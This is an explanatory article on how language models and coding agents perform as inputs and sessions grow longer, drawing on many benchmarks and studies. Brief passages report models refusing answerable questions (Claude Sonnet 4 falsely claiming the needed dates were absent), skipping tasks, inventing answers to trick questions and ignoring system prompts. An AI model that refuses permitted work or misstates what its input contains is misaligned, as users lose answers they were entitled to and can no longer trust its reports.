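A more realistic test used LongMemEval, a set of questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. Each of the 306 questions came with either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did much better with the short version. Extended reasoning raised scores on both versions but didn't close the gap. Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not contain the dates it needed, although it did. The results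 help in deciding whether to send a model a full chat history, but they can't isolate the effect of length, because the full history also contains distractors and the model has to search it.

In the last test, the model had to copy a list of 25 to 10,000 words that were all the same except one, such as "apples" among many copies of "apple". Accuracy fell with length for every model. Some models kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit, and Gemini models inserted words that weren't in the list, typically starting at 500 to 750 words. Opus 4 did not attempt 2.89% of the tasks, and GPT-4.1 did not attempt 2.55%.

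Chroma scored the copies by the share of the text that would need correcting, so a constant error rate per word would have given the same score at every length. Because scores got worse as the text got longer, the error rate must have risen. However, a list of identical words is an unusual input, since almost every token looks like the one the model has to copy next.

### When the model can recite the facts but not use them

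A model can fail on a long input because it doesn't find a fact or because it finds the fact but can't use it. Du and colleagues tried to isolate the second problem. They took short tasks that models usually do well, split each one into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. They always kept the evidence in one piece at the start of the input, where it is easiest to find.

The tasks were school maths problems, MMLU questions, short coding exercises and adding three of 50 variables whose values were given. In a separate run, the model had to recite the evidence and question, and a single wrong token counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy on the same questions fell by 24.2%.

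The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and finally hid the filler with an attention mask. The mask stops the model from taking in any information from the hidden tokens, but those tokens still count toward the position numbers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Task | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces | Llama-3.1-8B, hidden filler | Mistral-7B, hidden filler |
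| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Sum of three variables | 0.0 | 0.0 | −50.0 | −34.0 |
| School maths | −7.0 | +6.2 | −19.6 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | −1.0 | −3.9 | −21.1 | −11.8 |
| Coding | −3.1 | −1.8 | −50.0 | −7.9 |

The paper's summary gives the loss as 13.9% to 85% across five models, but that range can't cover every model and task. With spaces as filler, GPT-4o and Gemini added the variables perfectly at every length, and Gemini did better on school maths than it did without filler. Claude, the fifth model, has published results for the sums and for coding that are identical at every length, probably because of a copying error, so its results are best ignored.

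The masking result seems to rule out the usual explanations, that filler distracts the model or takes up its attention. With the filler hidden, the model processes exactly the same tokens as in the short version. Du and colleagues concluded that length alone lowers accuracy. If so, removing distracting text from a prompt would not be enough, and only a shorter prompt would help.

### What the masking test leaves unexplained

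The masked prompt differs from the short one only by a gap in the position numbers. The evidence might end at position 200 and the question begin at position 30,201, with nothing visible in between. Ordinary text has no such gaps, so the model hasn't learned to handle them during training. The drop in accuracy could come from the gap instead of the length.

Liu tested this by comparing accuracy with filler visible and with the same filler masked. In the secret-code task with 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 96–99% with the neutral filler visible and 48–54% with it masked. Masking, which was meant to remove a source of harm, lowered accuracy far more than the filler did, so the drop from masking is not a good estimate of how much length lowers accuracy.

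Spaces are not neutral either. Liu gave the same model MMLU questions with about 4,000 tokens of different fillers:

- 59.1% correct without filler
- 57.5% with visible neutral text
- 53.9% with the same text hidden
- 36.0% with visible spaces

This also weakens another experiment by Du and colleagues, in which they moved the evidence to the end, right next to the question, and still found losses of up to 20% with 30,000 spaces in front. A gap between evidence and question can't explain that result, but the spaces themselves may have caused it.

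It isn't settled whether a longer input by itself lowers accuracy on reasoning tasks. Liu's main experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters and a task that requires no reasoning, and Liu didn't test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens. The 1.6-point drop in that test is small, but it could be larger at 30,000 tokens.

Du and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. This raised Mistral-7B's score on school maths with 26,250 tokens of essay filler from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached with no filler. The method works only if the model can find the right evidence. A subagent helps a main session in the same way, by letting it work from the relevant evidence instead of the long input.

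### Same length, different content

To test the effect of content, Liu filled the same space with other statements about secret codes instead of neutral text. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

That figure exaggerates the model's weakness. The statements covered only 51 nouns, so many of them gave a different code for the river. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 conflicting codes on average, so no reader could have known which one the researcher meant.

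The unavoidable part of the loss can be calculated. Liu measured loss in nats, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the probability of the correct answer falls. If nothing distinguishes the correct code from *k* rivals, even an ideal model would give all *k* + 1 codes equal probability and lose ln(*k* + 1) nats. That is 0.69 nats with one rival, where the model lost 1.37, and 1.10 nats with two, where it lost 2.24. About half of the loss was unavoidable, and the rest was the model's own error.

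Statements with the same form but a different noun lowered accuracy very little. The five models still scored 97–100% on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens that contained no rival code. Longer inputs always contained at least one rival code, so Liu couldn't measure the effect of these statements separately at those lengths.

Contradictions of this kind are common in coding sessions. If an agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again, the window holds two versions of the same lines. Unlike in Liu's test, one version is correct, usually the newer one.

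Other experiments used distractors that don't contradict the answer. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on 20 excerpts of 50 words each, one of which contained the answer. The other 19 were the top results of a keyword search. In a second version, the researchers replaced 15 of those 19 with low-ranked excerpts, which left the length almost unchanged at about 1,500 tokens. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

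| Model | Answer excerpt only | 19 close distractors | 4 close, 15 weak |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |

Replacing the distractors recovered 6 of the 28 points that Phi-2 had lost and 4.5 of the 29.5 that Qwen had lost. Qwen's gain could be chance, and it vanished with 80-word excerpts. Competition therefore caused some of the loss, but most of it remained. The rest may come from the four close distractors, the number of excerpts or the length, which this experiment can't separate.

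Two other studies held length constant and also found that accuracy depends on content. In *MUDDLE* (2026), gpt-5-mini did about as well with random extra documents as with none, but slightly worse with the same amount of text on the same topic. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) kept the input at 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, and changed only the kind of distractor, from unrelated text to records about people with the same surname as the person in question. Accuracy varied with the kind of distractor.

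### Longer documents and more invented answers

Most real inputs combine all of these effects. Roig generated fictional business documents from a database, so the correct answer to every question was known in advance. The study tested 35 open-weight models at 32,000 tokens, of which 26 could also handle 128,000 tokens and 11 could handle 200,000. Every model ran at four temperature settings (temperature controls how random the output is), with eight runs each. The study used 172 billion tokens in total.

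Some questions needed information from one document and others from several. A third group, the trick questions, asked about people, companies or details that didn't appear in the documents, so any specific answer was made up. The table shows overall accuracy and the share of trick questions that got a made-up answer, both in percent, for six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, 32K | 128K | 200K | Invented, 32K | 128K | 200K |
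| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5 | 90.5 | – | 6.4 | 7.7 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9 | 87.9 | 82.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 37.7 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 71.6 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 57.1 | 17.6 | 10.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5 | 63.9 | 61.6 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 38.4 | – | 41.7 | 53.9 | – |

Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 28.3 points to a gain of 3.8. Llama 3.2 1B had the 3.8-point gain, but it was right less than 30% of the time at either length, so the gain is probably noise. Invented answers became more common in 19 of the 26 models and less common in the other seven. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens invented answers to more than 10% of the trick questions.

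Some models also failed to finish. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B got stuck in an endless loop on 14% of questions at a temperature of 0 and on 2% at a temperature of 1.

These results are a better guide to everyday use than a needle test, but they don't isolate the effect of length. Longer inputs contained more documents, so the model had more similar records to tell apart and, on multi-document questions, more information to combine. Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy on multi-document questions fell from 93% to 61% as the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, but only from 93% to 82% on single-document questions.

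### Four possible causes

**Diluted attention.** Since attention weights add up to 1, filler takes its share from the needed fact. Suppose that the fact has a score that is Δ higher than the score of each of *n* filler tokens. Its share of the attention is then

share = 1 / (1 + *n* · e^(−Δ)).

With Δ = 10, the fact gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 filler tokens, 42% among 30,000 and 2% among a million. For its share to stay constant as the filler grows a thousandfold, Δ would have to rise by ln 1,000, or about 7. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) adds that attention sinks at the start of the input leave even less attention for everything else.

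*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) used entropy to measure how widely a real model spreads its attention. Entropy rose from 4.44 nats at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000. This is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 1,180 tokens instead of about 85, a 14-fold increase for an input eight times as long. Sharpening the attention more for later positions recovered much of the lost retrieval accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause, the spread of attention, and accuracy changed too.

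**Distractors.** By the same formula, a distractor that scores as high as the needed fact takes as much attention as e^10 (about 22,000) neutral tokens in the example above. One distracting sentence can therefore lower accuracy as much as a long document. In Liu's experiments, the attention on the needed fact explained 35–58% of the variation in loss, while the logarithm of the length explained 2–8%. Liu didn't vary the attention directly, so this part of the evidence is only correlational.

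**Position encoding.** Rotary encodings may work less well over long distances, but they seem to be only part of the problem. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) found that accuracy and attention on the relevant text both fell with length, and fell faster without the rotary encoding. Query-guided encoding, from the paper mentioned earlier, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NOLIMA score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. With either encoding, the model lost about half its score between the two lengths.

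**Too little training on long inputs.** Models may have been trained on too few long inputs. Du and colleagues suspect that training biases models toward the positions they have seen most often. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* argues that diluted attention matters more than scarce training data. As evidence, it reports that briefly training a model on the input just before it answers kept the model's attention on the relevant text and raised its accuracy. Scarce training data could still play a role, since this remedy is itself a form of training. A direct test would require training several large models that differ only in how much long text their training data contains.

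### Does every model get worse?

Chroma and Roig both report that accuracy falls in every model, or nearly every one. That holds for their tests, but several results elsewhere show almost no decline:

- GPT-4o scored 90.4% on RULER QA1 at 4,000 tokens and 88.2% at 128,000.
- GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the variable sums with up to 30,000 spaces in the input.
- Qwen2.5-1.5B found the secret code in 32,000 tokens of neutral text almost every time.

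In these cases the task was easy for the model, and in the last two the filler contained nothing that resembled the answer. A model can also keep a perfect score as the input grows while its margin for error shrinks. In the secret-code test, Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss stayed near zero until the attention on the right statement had dropped to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. Once the margin is small, a few contradictory sentences may be enough to cause errors.

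In harder tests, a model whose accuracy barely falls up to one length can still lose much more at a longer one. GLM 4.7 had the smallest loss in Roig's comparison of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, only 3.2 points, but it lost another 26 by 200,000. Qwen3 Next declined more steadily, losing 6 points and then 5 over the same ranges.

A small drop in accuracy can also mean a large increase in errors. DeepSeek V3.1 went from 95.5% to 90.5%, one of the best results in the study, but its error rate more than doubled, from 4.5% to 9.6%. GLM 4.5 went from 97.4% to 87.4%, making nearly five times as many errors. The difference may not matter much to a user who has to check every answer anyway, but the error rate is the more relevant number for an agent that acts on each answer without a check.

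## How well do current models use windows of up to a million tokens?

The best models can now find a specific item in an input of up to a million tokens almost every time. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at copying the right one of eight near-identical items from inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. Models lose more accuracy when the answer depends on a chain of facts spread across the input. On one such test, Claude Mythos 5 (Claude Fable 5 with fewer safeguards) scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The length at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the task as well as the model.

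### MRCR: which of the tapir poems?

MRCR stands for multi-round coreference resolution. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, traces the test to Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5. OpenAI released its own version in April 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* explains how it works. The input is a long, artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for pieces of writing and the assistant supplies them. A tiny version could contain these six pieces:

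1. A poem about tapirs
2. A short story about tapirs
3. A poem about frogs
4. A poem about tapirs
5. A blog post about rocks
6. A poem about tapirs

At the end, the user asks for the third poem about tapirs, and the model has to copy out item 6. In the real test, two, four or eight of the requests, called needles, are identical. The rest of the conversation contains near misses, such as the story about tapirs and the poem about frogs. Every tapir poem matches the words of the question equally well, so the model also has to keep track of their order.

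The test gives partial credit. According to EvalScope's *OpenAI MRCR*, a page in the manual of a testing toolkit, the score is a sequence ratio, which measures how much of the answer agrees with the correct text:

ratio = 2*M* / *T*

*M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. If the poem has 1,000 characters and the model leaves out the last 200, the ratio is 1,600 / 1,800, or 0.89.

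### GraphWalks: follow the links

A reader could solve an MRCR problem in one pass from start to end. OpenAI released GraphWalks on the same day to test reasoning that can't be done that way. The prompt lists the links of a directed graph, a network in which each link points from one node to another. The nodes have random names, so the model can't rely on anything it learned in training. With letters as names, a small graph could be:

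A → B, A → C, B → D, C → D, C → E, E → A

One task is a breadth-first search, which explores the graph one layer at a time. To find the nodes two links away from A, the model first finds B and C, then follows their links to D and E. The other task asks for a node's parents, the nodes that link directly to it. The model can find D's parents, B and C, in one pass.

The search is harder because each lookup depends on earlier ones. If a model gets each lookup right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-lookup search without error 82% of the time. At 95% per lookup, that falls to 36%.

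GraphWalks results also include partial credit when model makers report them as F1. F1 combines precision, the share of listed nodes that are correct, with recall, the share of correct nodes that the model lists. If the answer has ten nodes and the model lists eight, seven of them correct, precision is 0.875, recall is 0.7 and F1 is 0.78.

### Long programs and missing lines

ProgramBench, published in 2026, tests agents on long coding tasks. The agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, and must write source code that behaves the same way, without internet access or tools that recover the original code. To rebuild the search utility ripgrep, for example, the agent could run the original on many inputs and write code that reproduces its output. Other tasks involve programs as large as the database SQLite. More than 247,000 automatic tests check whether the new programs behave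 like the originals.

The "Long context" section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports only this benchmark. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because even the original program failed too many of their tests, and it removed the benchmark's six-hour time limit. The runs ranged in length up to the full million-token window, but the section doesn't split the score by length. The result shows that the model can do long coding work, but not how much accuracy it loses as the window fills.

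Anthropic also ran the benchmark with a lead agent that could launch subagents, each with a limit of a million tokens. This setup had a higher final score than a single agent but used more tokens, so the gain may come as much from the extra work as from the extra context windows.

Models can also be poor at noticing what is absent. AbsenceBench (2025), by Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, gives a model a text and then a copy with parts removed, and the model must identify what is missing. For example, the text could be the list 117, 121, 125, 129, 133, 137, and the copy could omit 129. Willison reproduced some of the scores, in percent. Two of the models were tested with and without reasoning before the answer.

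| Kind of text | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Poems | 87.3 | 79.3 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 54.3 |
| Number lists | 95.4 | 85.2 | 96.0 | 91.4 | 57.5 |
| Code changes | 30.9 | 26.2 | 40.0 | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Average | 71.2 | 63.6 | 69.6 | 66.9 | 49.3 |

The poems had 100 to 1,000 lines and the code changes only 10 to 200 updated lines, so these models failed long before their windows were full. The researchers hypothesize that attention can pick out text that is there but has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Newer models have replaced all of these and may well do better. The task still matters because an agent that reviews a code change has to notice deleted lines.

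### Scores by input length

The next table shows results for recent models. For some of the newest, it gives a predecessor's results: GPT-6 Astra for GPT-6.2 Astra, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1 for Fable 5.2, and Gemini 3 Pro for Gemini 4. The GraphWalks figures are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as quoted by the developer site Agentpedia. The scores for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro are from *Long Context Benchmarks*, published in March 2026. The open-weight scores are from two Wizwand pages dated December 2025, *Complex retrieval and positional sorting on MRCR 128K~512K* and *Complex retrieval and positional sorting on MRCR 512K~1M*.

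| Model | Test | Input length (tokens) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | ---: |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 256K–512K | 100.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 512K–1M | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 256K–512K | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, 8 needles | 512K–1M | 73.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MRCR v2, 8 needles | about 1M | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 | MRCR v2, 8 needles | about 1M | 36.6 |
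| Gemini 3 Pro | MRCR v2, 8 needles | about 1M | 24.5 |
| QwenLong-L1.5-30B (open weights) | MRCR | 128K–512K | 34.9 |
| QwenLong-L1.5-30B (open weights) | MRCR | 512K–1M | 22.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, search | 256K | 91.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, search | 1M | 79.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, parents | 1M | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, search | 256K | 85.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, search | 1M | 68.1 |
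| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, parents | 1M | 83.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | ProgramBench | up to 1M | 87.6 |

Scores can be compared only within the same test. After Astra's release, Willison suggested that OpenAI may have "vanquished" a long-standing challenge. That looks right for picking out one of several similar passages, but OpenAI's launch page gives no GraphWalks score for Astra, so it doesn't show whether the model does equally well when it has to chain facts together.

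There is less evidence on open-weight models. QwenLong is a small research model, and Wizwand lists it under a different evaluation framework from the Gemini models on the same pages, so its results probably understate what the best open models can do. Larger open models can also decline steeply, as GLM 4.6 did in Roig's document study.

### Progress since 2025

The two-needle version of OpenAI's test at 128,000 tokens has not changed since its release. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 31.9% on it. GPT-4.1 reached 57.2% in April 2025, and GPT-5 reached 95.2% a few months later, according to LLM Stats. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the earlier reasoning models o1 and o3-mini scored only 22.1% and 18.7%.

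Once models had nearly solved that test, their makers moved on to eight needles and longer inputs, and models nearly solved that version within a year too. On inputs near a million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% in March 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 73.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in September.

Scores on GraphWalks have also improved. GPT-4.1 scored 19.0% on searches in inputs above 128,000 tokens, and Mythos 5 scored 79.4 on the million-token subset fourteen months later. This comparison is rougher because the length ranges differ and the scoring may too, but those differences can't account for a 60-point gap.

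### What the scores hide

Models can reason for a shorter or longer time before they answer, and makers usually publish results from high-effort settings. OpenAI's figures are the best scores at any effort setting. According to the notes on jc-aiwiki, Mythos 5 ran at its highest setting and Anthropic averaged five trials. A coding agent on a lower-effort setting may do worse.

Taking the best of several settings also raises a score slightly by chance. Suppose five settings all have a true accuracy of 90%, and a lab tests each on a different set of 100 questions. Each result has a standard error of 3 points, so the best of the five will on average be about 3.5 points too high.

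Extra reasoning also takes up room in the window. On AbsenceBench, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score by 7.6 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 2.7, but the models' reasoning was often longer than the original document.

An average of 96.3% is excellent for a single question but less reassuring for a long series. If the errors are independent and each one is a complete failure, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is 0.963²⁰, or 47%.

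The score for each length range is also an average, and the top range runs from 512,000 to a million tokens. If test lengths are spread evenly across that range and accuracy falls linearly from 100% at 512,000 tokens, an average of 96.3% means 92.6% accuracy at a million.

MRCR gives partial credit, so a score of 96.3% could come from a few wrong poems among many perfect copies, or from a small error in almost every copy. The difference matters to a coding agent, because one changed character in a line of code can break a program. Similarly, a model that passes 87.6% of the tests in ProgramBench hasn't necessarily rebuilt 87.6% of the programs completely.

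**The number of needles.** A score needs a baseline to mean much. Imagine a model that always finds all *n* needles but picks one at random, and suppose that a wrong poem earns 10% for accidental matches. Its expected score is

1/*n* + 0.1 × (1 − 1/*n*),

which is 55% with two needles, 33% with four and 21% with eight. GPT-4.1's 57.2% with two needles and Gemini 3 Pro's 24.5% with eight are both just above this guessing level, so the two models may have been about equally bad at keeping track of order. They didn't necessarily guess. A model could also choose correctly in some conversations and find nothing in others.

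The same model can get very different scores on different versions of a test with the same name. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.9% on LLM Stats' *MRCR 1M (pointwise)*, but 39.5 on Wizwand's MRCR page for 512,000 to a million tokens. Comparing either score with Gemini 3 Pro's 24.5% on MRCR version 2 with eight needles wouldn't show that Google's models got worse.

Anthropic and OpenAI have changed which long-context tests they report. Anthropic reported GraphWalks in its June 2026 system card, but only ProgramBench in the long-context section of its September card. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had no long-context section. OpenAI published both of its tests with GPT-4.1 but only MRCR with Astra, and the Claude and Gemini columns in the Astra results are empty. The March 2026 comparison is therefore the only one in the table in which models from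 all three companies took the same test.

Developers can have good reasons to switch tests. Anthropic argues that ProgramBench is closer to practical use, and a test can't measure further improvement once a model scores 100%. But a developer that chooses its own test each time can also drop one on which its new model looks weak, and readers can't tell when this has happened.

**Waiting time.** None of the scores includes speed. In OpenAI's first tests, GPT-4.1 took about 15 seconds to produce the first token with 128,000 tokens of input and a minute with a million. The Decoder reported that, in a livestream, the model needed more than a minute to find one inserted line in a 450,000-token log.

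### Where do the curves begin to fall?

Judging how well a model uses a long window also requires its score on short inputs, which the 2026 announcements mostly leave out. EvalScope divides the MRCR data into eight length ranges, starting at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. OpenAI's results for Astra cover only the two longest ranges.

The published scores still limit how much a model can have lost at longer lengths. No score can exceed 100, so a model that scores 91.5 at some length has lost at most 8.5 points compared with short inputs. The conclusions below use these limits and assume that scores don't rise with length.

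| Model | Task | When accuracy falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Find one obvious fact | No fall up to 1M |
| GPT-4.1 | MRCR, 2 needles | Well before 128K |
| GPT-5.4 | MRCR v2, 8 needles | Clear decline beyond 256K |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, 8 needles | At most 8.5 points by 256K–512K, then 17.7 more |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, 8 needles | None by 256K–512K, then 3.7 points |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, search | At most 8.9 points by 256K, then 11.7 more by 1M |
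| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, parents | At most 2.5 points by 1M |

How well a model uses a million-token window depends on the task, and GPT-4.1 is the clearest example. It found a single hidden fact at every position up to a million tokens. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, a paper by Google researchers, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash also answered simple factual questions accurately when the input nearly filled its window. On MRCR, however, GPT-4.1 dropped from about 80% on short inputs to around 50% with the full window, according to The Decoder. Its score had already fallen to 57.2% at 128,000 tokens, so about three-quarters of the loss came in the first eighth of the window.

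A newer model, Mythos 5, shows the same pattern on the two GraphWalks tasks. With a million tokens of input, it scored 97.5 on finding parents and 79.4 on the search. Both tasks use a long list of links as input, so most of the gap probably comes from the search's extra steps.

An accuracy curve can also look flat because it ends too early. GPT-5.2 seemed to hold up well, but *Long Context Benchmarks* points out that the model's results stopped at 256,000 tokens, the size of its window. The decline became visible only with GPT-5.4, which extended the window to a million tokens. A company that extends its model's window may seem to have a worse model than one that doesn't.

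Benchmark scores fall at much longer contexts than some users' reports suggest. In January 2025 Paul Gauthier, the developer of Aider, wrote that above roughly 25,000 to 30,000 tokens of code, every model seemed to get confused, stopped obeying its system prompt and made mistakes when copying code from the context. The models he used, such as GPT-4o, are long out of date, but he was also describing a different kind of failure. MRCR and GraphWalks measure whether a model can find and connect items in its input, and a model could do well on both while neglecting instructions from the start of a session.

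## Do agents get worse as their sessions grow longer?

Agents fail more often in long sessions than in short ones, but the growing context is only part of the reason. Long sessions also tend to involve harder tasks, more steps and more earlier mistakes. When researchers compared coding agents on the same task, the successful runs were slightly longer than the failed ones. The clearest evidence that a long history harms agents comes from web research tasks, where agents gave up or settled on doubtful answers with much of their context window unused.

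Complaints about long sessions are common. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of reports about programming with AI, draws on 96 sources about how sessions develop. They describe models that lose earlier context and developers who repeat the same prompt and patch without making progress. According to the review, these sources show that such problems occur, but not how often or under which conditions.

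### Hard tasks take longer and fail more

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that the failed runs of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones. A gap of this size can appear even if length does no harm at all. Suppose an agent tries 100 easy tasks, which take 20 steps each, and solves 90 of them. It also tries 100 hard tasks, which take 60 steps each, and solves 30. The average lengths are then:

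- Successful runs: (90 × 20 + 30 × 60) / 120 = 30 steps
- Failed runs: (10 × 20 + 70 × 60) / 80 = 55 steps

The failed runs are 83% longer, only because most of them were attempts at hard tasks.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) controlled for difficulty in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, which analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. Nearly every agent tried every bug, so they could compare the runs in two ways.

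- **Same agent, different tasks.** All 19 agents took more steps when they failed than when they succeeded, by 14.0% to 111.9%.
- **Same task, different agents.** On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and the failed ones 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 63% of these tasks.

The second comparison removes the effect of difficulty but adds differences between agents. The better agents read more code before their first edit and spent more of their steps on testing, so their runs may be longer because they work more thoroughly. Neither comparison isolates the effect of length. Together they show that a long run alone is a poor warning sign of failure, and Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against using it that way.

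In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared runs of the same agent on the same task. Eight models each worked on the same 500 bugs four times in one harness, OpenHands, and the researchers ranked the four runs on each bug by token cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, although the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the expensive runs, the agents went back to view and edit the same files much more often.

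This design can't separate cause from effect. An agent that is stuck keeps rereading files and therefore uses more tokens, but the extra text may also make it more likely to get stuck. Total tokens also exaggerate the differences in how full the window was, because the tokens processed grow roughly with the square of the number of requests. If all steps are about the same size, a run that processes twice as many tokens ends with a window only about 41% fuller.

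### Steps or tokens?

As in the GraphWalks example, small error rates add up over many steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, when a single error ruins a task, the chance of success falls to 50% after ln(0.5) / ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the accuracy per step. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Longer sessions can therefore fail more often even if the model's accuracy per step stays the same.

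Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the number of steps from the length of the context. The study covers nine models and 10,664 runs. The models range from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3 and include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so all of them are far behind current ones. In three of the four tasks, the model had to carry out 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 short operations: updating account balances, following a variable as its value changed, or making a series of edits to a short string. Mittal presented the same operations in three ways:

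- **Natural.** The model received one operation per turn and saw the full history.
- **Compressed.** It received one operation per turn but saw only a shortened history, with the current state carried forward.
- **Padded.** It received all the operations in a single prompt.

Mittal reports the decline as a slope, which is the change in the log-odds of success each time the number of operations doubles. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A success rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.20. The slope was −0.44 in the natural condition, −0.69 in the compressed one and −0.40 in the padded one, so each doubling multiplied the odds by about 0.64, 0.50 and 0.67 respectively.

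The table applies these slopes to a hypothetical model that starts at 90% with two operations. The real starting rates differed by model, task and condition.

| Operations | Natural (−0.44) | Compressed (−0.69) | Padded (−0.40) |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 85% | 82% | 86% |
| 8 | 79% | 69% | 80% |
| 16 | 71% | 53% | 73% |
| 32 | 61% | 36% | 65% |

In the real results, the natural condition had the highest success rate at every number of operations. The padded condition started lower and declined at about the same rate, while the compressed condition declined significantly faster. Mittal attributes the decline to "step count, not context length".

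The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The paper gives no token counts, but 32 short operations probably take up a few thousand tokens at most, so the context window filling up can't explain much of the decline.

The second half doesn't follow, because no condition added text while keeping the number of operations the same. The paper describes no filler in the "padded" condition, which only moves all the operations into one prompt. The compressed condition shortens the context but also removes information. Mittal writes that the model "loses the scaffold of its own prior reasoning" when the harness prunes the history. The faster decline therefore shows that missing information hurts, not that extra text is harmless. A direct test would keep 16 operations and put 10,000 or 100,000 tokens of unrelated text between them.

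In the fourth task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of nodes using its own tool calls. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with 2 or 4 links, 87% of the time with 8, and 13% with 16. No model did better than 33% with 16 links. These rates are rough, because all the published rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 15 runs.

The paper's forecast for real workloads is not credible because it contradicts the law the paper proposes, in which success equals reliability per step raised to the number of steps. The forecast uses an average reliability of 0.61 per step and predicts 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100, but the law gives only about 2% at 8 steps.

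### Earlier mistakes in the history

Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Earlier mistakes could have caused this drop, since a wrong balance makes later balances wrong too.

Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of past mistakes directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured how often the model updated the total correctly at turn 100.

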